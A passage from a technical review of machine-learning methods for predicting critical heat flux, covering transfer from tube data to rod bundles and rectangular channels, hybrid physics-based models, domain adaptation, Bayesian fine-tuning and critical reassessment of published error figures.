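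The choice of base formula hardly matters when there is plenty of data, because the network can learn to correct the formula's errors. With little data that correction is unreliable, so the result depends heavily on the formula. Furlong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-Based Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification*, tested both cases on tube dryout data, using two long-established tube correlations, Biasi and Bowring, as bases. Each entry in the table below is the mean error of an ensemble of 20 networks.

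| Training measurements | No base formula | Biasi base | Bowring base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,350 | 1.95% | 1.85% | 1.88% |
| 9 | 35.4% | 6.1% | 6.4% |

The correlations alone had errors of 6.9% and 6.8%, so with nine measurements nearly all the hybrids' accuracy came from them. A hybrid can also be less accurate than its base correlation. The nine-measurement Biasi hybrid had an error of 9.6% when the ensemble was replaced with a Bayesian network, which represents each weight as a probability distribution.

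A hybrid with a poor base formula can be barely more accurate than a network with no base. Furlong and colleagues tested two formulas on 60 data points from rectangular channels. The Sudo–Kaminaga correlation, which was fitted to such channels, had a mean error of 48%, while the Biasi correlation, a tube formula, had 16%. Hybrids trained from scratch had errors of 11.1% with the Sudo–Kaminaga base and 7.5% with the Biasi base, compared with 11.5% for a network with no base. Even a formula developed for the target geometry evidently needs to be tested on the target data.

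The 2006 lookup table already incorporates the public tube data, so a hybrid built on it can score too well on supposedly unseen tubes. The dryout study excluded the table for this reason. Bundle measurements avoid the problem because they were not used to build the table.

### Comparing the operating conditions

*Range coverage* is the share of target points for which every input lies between the lowest and highest values in the source data. It is easy to calculate, but a point can count as covered even when no source point resembles it. Suppose the tube tests include fast flow at low quality and slow flow at high quality, but never fast flow at high quality. A bundle point with fast flow at high quality would still count as covered, because each input is within its own range.

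*Convex hull coverage* is stricter. The convex hull is the smallest shape without dents that encloses all the source points. With two inputs, it is the outline of a rubber band stretched around the points. The missing combination in the example would lie outside it.

Checking whether test points lie within the hull of the training data has to include all the inputs at once. In the rectangular-channel study, a two-dimensional plot of two combined inputs showed only two of the 60 test points outside the hull, but 17 were outside when the calculation used every input. For annuli, Furlong and colleagues relied on the two-dimensional plot alone, so their conclusion that all 29 test points lay within the training data is weaker than it appears.

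A hull can also enclose large empty regions. *Nearest-neighbour distance* helps here, because it measures how far each target point is from the closest source point:

distance = √[(difference in input 1 ÷ s₁)² + (difference in input 2 ÷ s₂)² + …]

Each s is the standard deviation of that input in the source data, which puts millimetres and megapascals on a common scale. The distance means little on its own, so the engineer compares it with the typical distance between neighbouring source points.

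Furlong and colleagues applied all three measures to square-lattice bundles from the Electric Power Research Institute's database. They obtained the local conditions from CTF, a subchannel code that calculates the flow and temperature in each channel of a bundle.

| | Local inputs | Semilocal inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Bundle points within all tube ranges | 67.0% | 67.0% |
| Bundle points within the tube hull | 48.7% | 35.6% |
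| Median distance from a bundle point to the nearest tube point | 0.692 | 0.845 |
| Median distance between neighbouring tube points | 0.024 | 0.033 |

Diameter was the main cause of the gap. It exceeded the diameter of the widest tube at 33.0% of bundle points, which accounts for the entire shortfall in range coverage, and it contributed 48% of the average squared distance for local inputs. Every bundle's heated length was within the tube range, but adding length as an input still reduced hull coverage because the bundles combined length with the other conditions in ways the tube tests did not.

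The team estimated the hull from a subset of the tube data, so the true coverage may be higher. For local inputs, the distance from bundles to tubes is about 29 times the spacing between tube data points, but this probably overstates the gap because laboratories tend to run many similar tests on one tube, which packs the points tightly together. A fairer comparison might use the distance from one laboratory's tests to the nearest test by another. None of these measures can detect conditional shift.

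### Running tube models on bundles

To see how much the gap matters, Furlong and colleagues ran six tube-trained models and three traditional methods on the bundles without retraining any of them. CTF simulated each test at the power where the experimenters observed the boiling crisis. The team then found the point with the lowest departure from nucleate boiling ratio (DNBR) and compared the predicted CHF there with the measured value.

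Of the original 4,935 cases, 72 were dropped because the flow calculation did not converge. Most of those had mass fluxes below 500 kg/m²s, where about a quarter of the calculations failed, so the remaining 4,863 cases are less informative about slow flow. The table gives median absolute errors. W-3 is a correlation developed for rod bundles.

| Method | Tubes, median error | Bundles, median error | Bundles, share off by more than 25% |
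|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 lookup table | 11.86% | 23.47% | 45.71% |
| Bowring correlation | 32.51% | 36.89% | 64.57% |
| W-3 correlation | – | 24.50% | 48.96% |
| Network alone, local | 7.61% | 20.24% | 38.70% |
| Hybrid table, local | 6.92% | 15.46% | 29.10% |
| Hybrid Bowring, local | 7.71% | 28.67% | 56.71% |
| Network alone, semilocal | 5.43% | 18.33% | 31.96% |
| Hybrid table, semilocal | 5.05% | 21.76% | 43.24% |
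| Hybrid Bowring, semilocal | 5.54% | 20.55% | 41.29% |

The local hybrid table had the lowest median error, about a third below that of the table alone. This is good evidence that a correction learned from tubes can be useful in bundles. However, 29% of the hybrid table's predictions were off by more than a quarter, so it is still far from accurate enough to be a safety model.

Tube scores were a poor guide to which model would do best on bundles. The three local models were within one percentage point of each other on tubes but 13 points apart on bundles. The semilocal hybrid table was the best model on tubes but only slightly better than the plain table on bundles.

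The local hybrid Bowring model did worse than both the lookup table and W-3. The Bowring correlation looked like a good base in the dryout study, with an error of 6.8%, but that study used only conditions within the correlation's range of validity. CTF applied it much more widely, and its errors were large even on tubes. The network learned to cancel those errors in tubes, but in bundles, where many inputs fell outside the tube data, its correction no longer matched the correlation's error.

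Hull coverage did not predict which models would have lower errors either. Semilocal inputs had lower coverage than local inputs but gave a lower median error, both for the network alone and for the hybrid Bowring model. Low coverage is better treated as a reason to test more carefully than as a forecast of the error. Splitting the baseline results into cases inside and outside the hull would be useful. Large errors outside the hull would suggest that the tube data are too sparse, while equally large errors inside it would suggest conditional shift.

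All nine methods underpredicted CHF at the median, which is the safe direction. The local hybrid table had the smallest bias and the most balanced errors, so it lost some of this accidental conservatism. A safety limit has to make up for that loss explicitly.

### Errors that come from the flow calculation

In most of these bundle tests, the local conditions come from CTF calculations rather than measurements, and they depend on the assumed strength of turbulent mixing between neighbouring channels. More mixing carries heat away from the hottest channel, which lowers the calculated quality there and usually raises the predicted CHF. In one representative bundle, changing only the mixing coefficient changed the DNBR at the critical location by more than 45%.

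This makes it hard to tell where an error comes from. Suppose a CHF model predicts 10% too low at the true local conditions, but the code assumes too much mixing, which raises the prediction by 10%. The model will look almost perfect. An accurate CHF model would look worse because it would have no error to offset the code's.

The report that accompanied the bundle database recommended a mixing coefficient of 0.02, but its compilers had chosen that value to minimise the error of their own CHF correlation, so using it would have favoured methods that resemble that correlation. Furlong and colleagues instead used a formula that Rogers and Rosehart had derived from mixing experiments, and used the same flow calculation for all nine methods. That is a sensible choice, though they acknowledge that the formula may not give the correct coefficients. If real mixing is stronger than the formula predicts,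 every CHF prediction should be higher, and the least biased model could start to overpredict. Repeating the baseline with several plausible coefficients would show whether the ranking of the methods changes.

The size of the error also depends on what the engineer holds fixed. In the *direct substitution method*, the engineer looks up the CHF at the quality calculated from the measured power. In the *heat balance method*, the engineer finds the power at which the heat flux equals the predicted CHF, letting the quality change with the power. Suppose a test reached the boiling crisis at 1,000 kW/m² and a quality of 0.30, where a table predicts 1,300 kW/m². The error is 30% by direct substitution. Raising the heat flux to 1,100 kW/m² might increase the quality to 0.35, where the table also predicts 1,100 kW/m², so the error by heat balance is only 10%.

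The effect is large in real data. In *Assessment of CHF Data Base for Square and Non-square Lattice Rod Bundles*, 황, 지 and 장 (2001) applied the 1995 edition of the tube table to 9,115 measurements from uniformly heated bundles. The ratio of predicted to measured CHF had a standard deviation of 11.6% with heat balance and 32.3% with direct substitution. With heat balance, a tenfold increase in the mixing coefficient raised the average prediction by about 10%, much less than the swing in CTF's DNBR.

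Inlet-based models also predict the heat flux for a fixed inlet condition, so they benefit in the same way, which partly explains their very low errors on tubes. The bundle assessment used direct substitution for its traditional methods and evaluated the networks at the same imposed power. That suits a DNBR calculation, which also compares CHF with the heat flux at the simulated conditions. But it means that comparing the assessment's 15.46% error with an error from a heat-balance study doesn't show which model is better.

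### Eight tests and a flattering average

The earlier study by Furlong and colleagues seems much more encouraging. It used the same kind of local models on eight tests of a five-by-five bundle from Combustion Engineering, a reactor vendor. They reported a mean relative error of 1.30% for the hybrid table, compared with 21.31% for the table alone.

The hybrid's errors in the eight tests were +6.15, +4.17, −14.76, +13.52, +2.90, +3.19, −5.71 and +0.91%. They average 1.30% only because positive and negative errors cancel, and the mean absolute error is 6.4%. The other five methods had only negative errors, so their averages were as large as their mean absolute errors. Comparing signed averages therefore overstated the hybrid's advantage. The hybrid still has the lowest mean absolute error, followed by the network alone at 14.8%.

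The sign of the error matters more for safety than its size. The five less accurate methods underpredicted CHF in all eight tests, while the hybrid table overpredicted it in six. Furlong and colleagues call this positive bias undesirable for practical use.

Eight tests are too few to establish even the direction of the bias. Dropping the test with an error of −14.76% would raise the average from 1.3% to 3.6%. If the tests were independent, a standard 95% interval for the true average error would run from about −6% to +8%. These tests provide less information than independent ones would, because the two series used almost identical bundles and the boiling crisis always appeared on the same rod. Rare failures are even harder to detect. If a model made a dangerous error in 10% of conditions, eight independent tests would miss it 43% of the time.

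The hybrid table's median absolute error was 4.9% in the eight tests but 16.1% in the larger study's 2,396 five-by-five cases, which suggests how far a small sample can mislead. Part of the difference may come from the mixing coefficient, which earlier researchers had optimised for the small test bundle. No such calibration was available for most of the larger database. The small study also took the predicted CHF at the measured location instead of searching for the lowest DNBR. It was a reasonable trial of the software, but its 1.30% should not be used as evidence of accuracy in bundles.

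### When heating is uneven

The public tube file covers only uniform heating, while reactor fuel produces more heat at some heights than at others. The boiling crisis at a given point depends partly on upstream heating, which affects the bubbles or liquid film that reach that point. Uneven heating can therefore cause conditional shift, much as spacer grids do.

Bourisaw, McCants and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation of Published Non-Uniform Axial Power Data for Phase II*, compiled 651 tests on uniformly heated tubes and 888 on unevenly heated ones. Their semilocal network, trained on the uniform tests, predicted held-out uniform tests fairly accurately but was much less accurate on the uneven ones. They give no error figure for the network and have not rerun it since correcting the dataset. The root-mean-square error of older methods also rose on the uneven tests, from 27% to 74% for the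 Bowring correlation and from about 20% to 36% for the lookup table, even with a correction for the heating profile.

The bundle assessment seems to contradict this. Furlong and colleagues found that the local hybrid table had a median error of 14.6% in 3,396 uniformly heated cases and 14.9% in 1,467 unevenly heated ones. The share of errors above 25% fell from 32% to 22%. Uneven heating did not consistently increase the semilocal models' errors either, although the team had suspected that heated length would be a handicap.

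Differences in thermodynamic quality may explain some of the disagreement. Park, Lee and colleagues (2001), in *Prediction of Critical Heat Flux in a Tube*, examined 856 tests on unevenly heated tubes. The lookup table worked well from local conditions alone when the water was far below boiling, at qualities under −0.2. In most other tests it overpredicted the critical power by about 10% on average, and by 25% for one set of tubes with the most heat near the inlet. A dataset with many strongly subcooled points could therefore make the effect of uneven heating look small even if it is serious under other conditions.

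The bundle comparison is also indirect because its uniform and uneven groups contain different bundles, so a difference in grids or operating conditions could mask the effect of heating. The models generally underpredicted CHF in bundles, so if uneven heating pushed predictions upward, it might have improved some scores. This offset can't be the whole explanation, because the plain lookup table got worse. The tube experiments isolate the heating profile better and include more extreme shapes, such as sharp local spikes. Despite the missing error figure, they are the stronger evidence that a network trained on uniform heating does not capture everything needed to predict CHF under uneven heating.

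Engineers have a traditional remedy in Tong's F-factor:

CHF with uneven heating = CHF with uniform heating ÷ F

F is a weighted average of the upstream heat flux, with nearby stretches counting most, divided by the local heat flux. If heating is stronger upstream, F is above 1 and the predicted CHF falls. For example, an F of 1.1 lowers a predicted CHF of 2,000 kW/m² to about 1,820 kW/m².

In *Deep Ensemble Algorithm for CHF Prediction under Uniform/Nonuniform Axial Profile Conditions*, Yoon and Kim (2025) combined this factor with 20 networks trained on about 20,000 measurements from uniformly heated tubes. The combination underpredicted CHF in unevenly heated tubes. This error is in the safe direction, but engineers cannot assume the same for a bundle, where grids and mixing also alter the flow. An engineer who adds the factor to a transferred model should rerun the unadapted baseline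 with the factor included, and examine subcooled and boiling conditions separately.

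## Adapting the model to the target data

In their bundle assessment, Furlong and colleagues propose retraining the tube models on a subset of the bundle data so that the models can learn the effect of the heated equivalent diameter in a bundle. The closest completed experiment uses the 400 rectangular-channel tests. The main decision in such work is how much of the model to retrain on a small dataset.

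### How much of the network to retrain

A network with five inputs, three hidden layers of 32 units each and one output has 2,337 adjustable weights. An engineer can retrain all of them or only a few.

| Method | What changes | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen reuse | A new output layer | 33 |
| Partial fine-tuning | Output layer and last hidden layer | 1,089 |
| Full fine-tuning | Everything | 2,337 |

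Frozen reuse assumes that the tube network already combines pressure, mass flux and the other inputs in useful ways, and that only the final sum needs to change. Partial fine-tuning relies on the common pattern of general features in early layers and features specific to the source task in later ones. In their paper on rectangular channels, Furlong and colleagues describe choosing which layers to retrain by unfreezing them one at a time, starting near the output, until the validation error stops falling. Full fine-tuning uses the source weights only as a starting point.

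About 30 target points are too few to determine even the 33 weights of a new output layer. In the linear example with g = 0.2, a least-squares fit of 33 weights needs 199 points just to match the unadapted source model. With so few points, it is safer to keep the old output layer and fit only an overall scale and offset, or to penalise any larger change heavily.

With 300 points, there is enough data to train a new output layer, and partial or full fine-tuning is worth trying if it is constrained. With 3,000, the measurements outnumber the network's weights. Full fine-tuning is then the natural choice, because freezing layers mainly prevents the network from learning features that tubes lack. However, a model trained from scratch may do nearly as well. These are rough guides, since small steps and early stopping make a network less flexible than its weight count suggests.

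Published comparisons don't agree on how many layers to freeze. *Accurate Screening of Functional Materials with Machine-Learning Potential and Transfer-Learned Regressions* (2025) adapted a ten-layer network to Heusler alloys, a family of often magnetic metals. Accuracy rose as more layers were frozen, up to seven, and then fell. *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials for Phonon and Thermal Properties* (2026) used small datasets for 53 materials and found that the number of frozen layers hardly mattered.

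One energy study seems to offer only limited support for freezing nearly all of a pretrained network. Zaregarizi and Yavari (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Transfer Learning for Cross-Building Energy Forecasting*, pretrained a network on a Danish building and adapted it to a Swiss one. Retraining only the 455 output weights gave a mean absolute error of 0.0051, against 0.0068 for retraining all 806,000 weights. They suggest that full fine-tuning overwrote useful source features, but that doesn't explain why the two intermediate settings did worse than either extreme, at 0.0145 and 0.0170. By squared error, every adapted model was also worse than a constant forecast at the test average, and repeating the previous day's demand appears to have had a lower absolute error (0.0044) than any of them.

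However many layers are retrained, a low learning rate helps the network keep what it learned from the source data. *Fine-tuning MLIP foundation models* (2026), which studied networks that predict the forces between atoms, found that full fine-tuning was stable only with a lower learning rate and heavier averaging of the weights over recent steps than in training from scratch.

### Holding weights near their source values

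A penalty can restrain fine-tuning more directly. The best-known version, L2-SP (the letters SP stand for "starting point"), adds the squared distance from the source weights to the training loss:

loss = target error + α × Σ(w − w₀)²

Here w is a current weight, w₀ its source value and α the strength of the penalty. Suppose the tube data gave a weight of 2 and the channel data alone would give 3. If the target error is c × (w − 3)², the loss is lowest at w = (3c + 2α)/(c + α). When c and α are both 1, this weight is 2.5. If the error is a sum over measurements, ten times as much data raises c to 10 and moves the weight to 2.91. The source therefore counts for less as target data accumulate, as it should according to the linear theory.

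*Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* (2018) introduced L2-SP for image classifiers, where it improved accuracy and added less than 1% to the calculations in a training step. L2-SP did less well in later tests where source and target differed. *Rethinking the Hyperparameters for Fine-tuning* (2020) found that ordinary weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero, was very competitive on photographs of birds, cars, aircraft and flowers. In *Non-binary deep transfer learning for image classification* (2021), L2-SP did worse than weight decay on datasets unlike the source. The best results there usually came from using L2-SP on the lower layers and weight decay on the upper ones.

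The choice of which weights to penalize also matters. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) got much better results from L2-SP by exempting some weights, which let the network add a new feature while incurring little penalty. A bundle model may need the same exemption. If an engineer adds the distance from the last spacer grid as an input, the tube data provide no source values for its weights, and a penalty that pulls them toward zero will suppress the effect the engineer wants to capture.

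### Scaling, stopping and signs of trouble

Before training, engineers usually standardise each input by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The trained weights are valid only for inputs scaled with the same mean and standard deviation. For example, if the tube diameters have a mean of 8 mm and a standard deviation of 3 mm, and the channel diameters have a mean of 3.5 mm and a standard deviation of 0.8 mm, then a 4.3 mm channel becomes +1 under the channel scaling. In the tube network's training data, +1 meant an 11 mm tube. Furlong and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting the scaling for their transferred models to the source and target training data together.

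A scaling problem can make fine-tuning look more effective than it is. In the building study, Zaregarizi and Yavari scaled each building separately so that its training data ran from 0 to 1, yet the unadapted model had an error of 15.0. An error that large probably reflects mismatched scales more than any difference between the buildings, so the 99.9% improvement they report after fine-tuning is weak evidence that transfer helped.

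Early stopping ends training when the validation error has not improved for a set number of passes through the data. The rectangular-channel study used a limit of 20 passes, with 320 tests for training, 20 for validation and 60 for the final test. An error estimate from 20 validation points is noisy. The from-scratch network's errors had a standard deviation of 18% on the test points, so an average over 20 similar points would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points, which is larger than the 2.2-point gain from ordinary fine-tuning. The team also used the validation points to choose among 80 configurations of each model, so the chosen configuration's validation score probably understated its error on new data.

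The problem gets worse with less data. In *Ensembles of physics-enhanced neural networks for the prediction of critical heat flux*, Pedroni (2025) trained some networks on 10 measurements and used 3 more to decide when to stop. He compensated by keeping the networks very small and averaging the predictions of 2,000 of them after discarding outliers. These networks were trained on 100 resampled datasets, with 20 random starts for each. Another option is a stopping rule that needs no target outputs. *SelfAdapt* (2025), which adapts a model that outlines cells in microscope images, decides when to stop by monitoring how far the network's internal features have moved from their starting values.

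A model is overfitting if its error on the target training data keeps falling while the validation error rises. Forgetting is easier to miss because it raises the error on source data, which engineers often stop checking once fine-tuning begins. Engineers can check for it by setting aside some tube tests before pretraining and scoring the model on them before and after fine-tuning. Some increase in the tube error is natural if channels follow a different rule, but an increase is more worrying at conditions that no channel test covers, because tube data are the only evidence there.

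### Training a network to hide the source of its data

Fine-tuning alone does nothing about covariate shift. A *domain-adversarial neural network* tries to reduce it by producing features that look alike for both datasets. One part of the network, the feature extractor, turns the inputs into features. A second part predicts the output from them, and a third, the domain classifier, predicts which dataset each case came from. The alignment works as follows:

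1. Draw a batch with equal numbers of tube and channel tests, repeating channel tests as needed.
2. Pass their inputs through the extractor.
3. Have the classifier estimate the probability that each test came from a channel.
4. Adjust the classifier's weights to improve those estimates.
5. Adjust the extractor's weights to make the same estimates worse.

The fifth step uses *gradient reversal*. A weight's gradient is the rate at which the classifier's loss changes as that weight increases. If the gradient is +0.3 for one extractor weight, ordinary training would lower that weight to reduce the loss. Gradient reversal multiplies the gradient by −r, where r sets the strength of the effect. With r = 0.5 the gradient becomes −0.15, and at a learning rate of 0.01 the weight rises by 0.0015.

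If the features carry no information about which dataset a sample came from, the classifier does no better than chance and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Ben-David and colleagues used the same kind of classifier to estimate the distance between two domains, so the method in effect shrinks that distance. In the original design, the output predictor trains on source data at the same time, which keeps the features useful for predicting the output. Keeping the features useful can conflict with removing information about the dataset, and training may oscillate or collapse.

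### Why alignment leaves conditional shift in place

In the earlier example, the two bundles differ only in their mixing vanes. If the inputs don't include the vanes, the classifier can't distinguish the bundles even before alignment, so gradient reversal has nothing to remove. The critical heat flux (CHF) still differs between the bundles, and alignment can't correct this because it changes only the features, not the CHF that goes with them.

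Alignment can even make predictions worse. The rectangular channels span a much narrower range of diameters than the tubes, so diameter is a strong indicator of which group a test came from. The extractor can make the groups harder to distinguish by discarding information about diameter. But under the lookup table's correction, CHF is about 41% higher in a 4 mm tube than in an 8 mm one, so the output predictor needs that information. In Ben-David's terms, the distance shrinks while the joint error grows. Detecting this requires measured target outputs, so a further stage of training on target data has to follow.

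### Bayesian fine-tuning

A Bayesian neural network stores a mean and a standard deviation for each weight instead of a single number. In Bayesian fine-tuning, the transferred weight is the starting mean, and the engineer chooses a standard deviation based on how much to trust that weight. Furlong and colleagues used 0.1 because they thought their software's default of 0.05 was too narrow for a large shift.

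Training balances the fit to the target data against a penalty for departing from the starting distribution. If a weight's standard deviation stays the same, the penalty for moving its mean from m₀ to m is

(m − m₀)² / (2s²)

where s is that standard deviation. With s = 0.1, moving a weight by 0.1 costs 0.5 and moving it by 0.3 costs 4.5. This is L2-SP again, except that the network also learns how uncertain each weight is.

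To make a prediction, the software draws many complete sets of weights (Furlong's team drew 200) and runs the network with each. The average of the outputs is the predicted CHF, and their spread measures uncertainty about the model. The network also predicts the random scatter of the measurements at each condition. An engineer still has to check that these uncertainties match the actual errors before using them in a safety limit.

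### Three stages and their losses

Furlong and colleagues combine pretraining, alignment and Bayesian fine-tuning in a method they call the staged Bayesian domain-adversarial neural network. The first stage trains an ordinary network on N_S source cases by minimising the mean squared error between the measured output y and the prediction ŷ:

stage 1 loss = (1/N_S) × Σ(y − ŷ)²

The second stage aligns the features. With d = 0 for a source case, d = 1 for a target case and q the classifier's estimated probability that d = 1, the classifier minimises

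stage 2 loss = −(1/(N_S + N_T)) × Σ[d·ln q + (1 − d)·ln(1 − q)]

where N_T is the number of target cases. The extractor receives −r times this loss. The strength r is zero during a warm-up period and then rises as r_max × [2/(1 + e^(−kp)) − 1], where p is the fraction of the remaining training completed. With k = 10, it reaches 46% of its maximum a tenth of the way through and 99% by the halfway point.

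The third stage trains the Bayesian network on target data alone:

stage 3 loss = (1/N_T) × Σ[½·ln(2πσ²) + (y − ŷ)²/(2σ²)] + (β/N_T) × KL

Here σ is the predicted scatter, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the total penalty for moving the weight distributions, and β sets the strength of that penalty. The part in square brackets penalizes a σ that is too small for the error. For an error of 200 kW/m², raising σ from 100 to 200 kW/m² cuts the second term from 2 to 0.5 and adds only 0.69 to the first. As before, dividing by N_T reduces the source's influence as target data accumulate.

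Unlike the original design, the second stage keeps the output predictor frozen and gives it no influence on the extractor. This avoids the conflicting updates that destabilise ordinary adversarial training, but it also means that the stage 2 loss doesn't reward features that predict CHF. An extractor that gave every test the same features would satisfy that loss perfectly. To prevent this, the method relies on the pretrained starting point, a gradual increase in r and early stopping. It relies on the third stage to repair any damage.

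### A synthetic test

Furlong's team first tried the method on an invented function of five inputs. The target version applied a nonlinear transformation to three of the inputs and changed several coefficients slightly. The source had 5,000 training points. The table gives the mean relative error on 250 target test points, averaged over 20 training runs.

| Target training points | From scratch | Fine-tuned | Staged |
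|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 9.56% | 9.19% | 6.71% |
| 150 | 7.29% | 6.63% | 4.43% |
| 250 | 5.82% | 5.25% | 3.61% |
| 500 | 4.01% | 3.54% | 2.75% |

Ordinary fine-tuning helped only slightly. The staged method did much better. With 75 data points, it cut the share of errors above 10% from 34% to 21% and outperformed a network trained from scratch on 150.

The experiment doesn't show which stage reduced the error. The staged model averages 200 sampled networks for each prediction, while its competitors are single networks, and averaging usually reduces error on its own. A fair test would add a Bayesian network trained from scratch and another fine-tuned without alignment. There may also have been little for alignment to correct. As written, the formulas bend the inputs inside the target function, so if the networks received the original inputs and both datasets sampled them in the same way, there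 was no covariate shift to remove.

Even in the smallest case, each method also had 250 labelled target points for tuning and early stopping, in addition to the 75 training points. An engineer with only 75 measurements would have to set some of them aside for validation.

### From tubes to rectangular channels

The test on real data used the public tube data as the source and the 400 channel tests, which R. A. DeBortoli and colleagues had run at the Bettis laboratory in Pennsylvania, as the target. Some networks were trained to predict CHF directly, and others to correct three established formulas. The table gives mean relative errors on the 60 test points, averaged over 100 training runs.

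| | No formula | Biasi | Bowring | Sudo–Kaminaga |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | – | 15.59% | 19.97% | 47.76% |
| From scratch | 11.45% | 7.45% | 8.14% | 11.09% |
| Fine-tuned | 9.27% | 6.87% | 7.80% | 8.96% |
| Staged | 7.43% | 5.03% | 5.64% | 6.28% |

Transfer lowered the mean error in every column, and the staged method always had the lowest error. But the Biasi formula, which takes a few lines of code, reduced the error about as much as pretraining, alignment and Bayesian fine-tuning together. A from-scratch network that corrected the formula had a mean error of 7.45%, against 7.43% for the staged network without a formula. Biasi's formula was fitted to tube experiments, so both approaches draw on tube data. Their benefits partly overlap, since each alone removes about 4 percentage points from the error of the plain from-scratch network, and the two together remove 6.4.

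When a decent formula is already available, ordinary fine-tuning adds only 0.58 points with Biasi and 0.34 with Bowring. The staged hybrid's further gain is larger, but the comparisons missing from the synthetic test are missing here too.

The learned models made their largest errors on one measurement, which had the lowest CHF in the dataset (151 kW/m²) and strongly affects the results. Over 100 runs, the plain from-scratch network's error on it ranged from 33% to 267%. An error of 267% must be an overprediction unless the network predicted a negative heat flux, so the model could predict more than three times the true CHF at the point with the least cooling capacity. Adaptation improved the average error but made the worst error larger. The staged Biasi hybrid's worst error averaged 47%, while the formula alone was never off by more than 34%.

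By a rough calculation, excluding that point lowers the plain from-scratch model's error from 11.5% to 9.6% and the staged model's error from 7.4% to 6.2%. The from-scratch Biasi hybrid's error also falls to 6.2%, so using the formula still gives the same error as transfer.

The published intervals, such as 5.03 ± 0.07% for the staged Biasi hybrid, are very narrow because they show only how much the average error changes when the same model is retrained on the same data from different random seeds. They leave out the uncertainty from which 60 tests were in the test set. The individual errors had a standard deviation of 6.8%, so this uncertainty alone would be about ±1.7 points if the tests were independent. The methods were evaluated on the same tests, so their ranking is more certain than their absolute errors.

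The tests came from four channels, and the random split almost certainly put measurements from every channel in both the training and the test set. The errors therefore measure how well the model predicts new conditions in channels it was trained on. Predicting a fifth channel could be harder, and only a split that holds out whole channels would show how much harder. The study also gives no separate error for the 17 test points outside the training hull.

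The networks also used inlet subcooling as an input, which suits a closed channel but not a bundle. The experiment is good evidence that tube data can help with a new geometry when about 320 target tests are available for training, but it doesn't show what error to expect in a bundle.

### Gaussian processes for two datasets

Small datasets also suit methods that involve no fine-tuning. A *Gaussian process* treats the unknown function as random and uses a formula, the kernel, to say how closely the outputs at two conditions should agree. It returns an estimate and an uncertainty, which grows with distance from the data. *Multi-fidelity surrogates for mechanics of composites* (2026) reviews versions that link a plentiful, less relevant dataset to a scarce, more relevant one. For CHF, the simplest would be

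channel CHF = ρ × tube CHF + δ

with one Gaussian process for the tube CHF and another for the difference δ. Suppose the tube model predicts 2,000 kW/m² and ρ is 0.9. Far from any channel test, the prediction falls back to 1,800 kW/m², with an uncertainty that includes the full expected size of δ. A fine-tuned network gives no such warning unless the engineer adds one.

A single ρ is too simple if, for example, channels have a higher CHF than tubes in slow flow and a lower one in fast flow, and δ must then make up the difference. More flexible versions replace ρ with a learned function but are harder to train. The amount of data is also an obstacle, because an exact Gaussian process for all 24,579 tube measurements needs a table of about 600 million correlations. Engineers would have to use an approximation or a subset of the measurements.

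*Transfer Learning Architectures for Scalable Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2026) compared eleven transfer-learning networks with four Gaussian-process methods on nine tasks. The networks did better on most of the molecular and materials problems, while Gaussian processes worked very well where their assumptions held. The tasks were searches for the best candidate, so accuracy near the optimum mattered more than accuracy everywhere. On tube dryout data, Furlong and colleagues found that deep Gaussian processes, which stack Gaussian processes in layers, did worse than network ensembles and Bayesian networks by most measures.

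### Sharing data among many small groups

Rod-bundle data come in many small groups, one for each test section. *Active learning for regression in engineering populations* (2024) describes a *hierarchical Bayesian model*, which gives each group its own parameters but assumes that these parameters come from a common distribution. This is a compromise between fitting a separate model to each group, which would be unreliable with few tests, and pooling all the data, which would ignore real differences between designs.

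Suppose a tube model needs a correction factor for each bundle design. The factors vary between designs with a standard deviation of 0.10, and individual tests scatter around their design's factor by 0.15. The weight on a new design's own average, after n tests, is

0.10² / (0.10² + 0.15²/n)

With five tests, the weight on the new design's own test average is 0.69. If those tests average 1.20 and the typical design has 1.05, the estimate for the new design is about 1.15. With 47 tests, the average number per section in the rod-bundle database, the weight rises to 0.95.

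This has the same form as the best blend in the linear example, where a single small dataset gave a poor estimate of the gap g. A hierarchical model can estimate the typical gap from all 235 test sections, which helps with a new bundle that resembles earlier ones. If the new grid is unlike any of them, the common distribution may shift its estimate in the wrong direction.

The numerical evidence comes from outside engineering. In *Learning Dynamical Systems from Multiple Sparse Datasets* (2026), a hierarchical model of predator and prey populations had an error of 8.26, compared with 11.77 for separate Bayesian models and 17.17 for least squares. Engineers have applied the same approach to ship coatings, in *Coating Breakdown Prediction for Ships and Inspection Planning* (2026), and to wind-turbine foundations. For the foundations, Brealy (2024) found in *Multitask learning for improved scour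 detection* that it made anomaly detection more robust.

### Physics in the loss or in the source data

Instead of training a network to correct a formula, an engineer can train it to predict CHF directly and penalise it for straying from the formula:

loss = (1 − w) × error against data + w × difference from formula

Pedroni compared the two on tube data, using the 2006 lookup table and the Liu model, which calculates when a thin layer of liquid beneath the vapour dries out. Used alone, the table had a mean error of 19.8% and the Liu model 21.6%.

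| Training points | Network alone | Table + correction | Liu + correction | Penalty toward table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.0% | 32.5% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| 50 | 25.7% | 19.5% | 11.9% | 19.2% |
| 100 | 22.9% | 18.3% | 8.7% | 19.2% |
| 1,000 | 12.3% | 8.6% | 4.1% | no benefit |

With ten data points, the learned correction made the table's predictions much less accurate, while the penalty kept the network's predictions close to the table's. The penalty became less useful with more data, because a network that imitates the table can hardly become more accurate than it. The best penalty weight, w, fell from 0.4 at 10 points to 0.2 at 100 and zero at 1,000. The results based on the table also overstate accuracy somewhat, as does any test of the table on tubes.

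Surprisingly, the corrected Liu model with 100 points came close to the 7.7% error of a plain network trained on 17,205. Before relying on a gain that large, an engineer should check whether the Liu prediction contains information about the inlet, because the network could combine that with outlet quality to recover CHF from the heat balance. All these tests used only tubes, so they show how much physics helps when data are scarce, but not when the geometry also changes.

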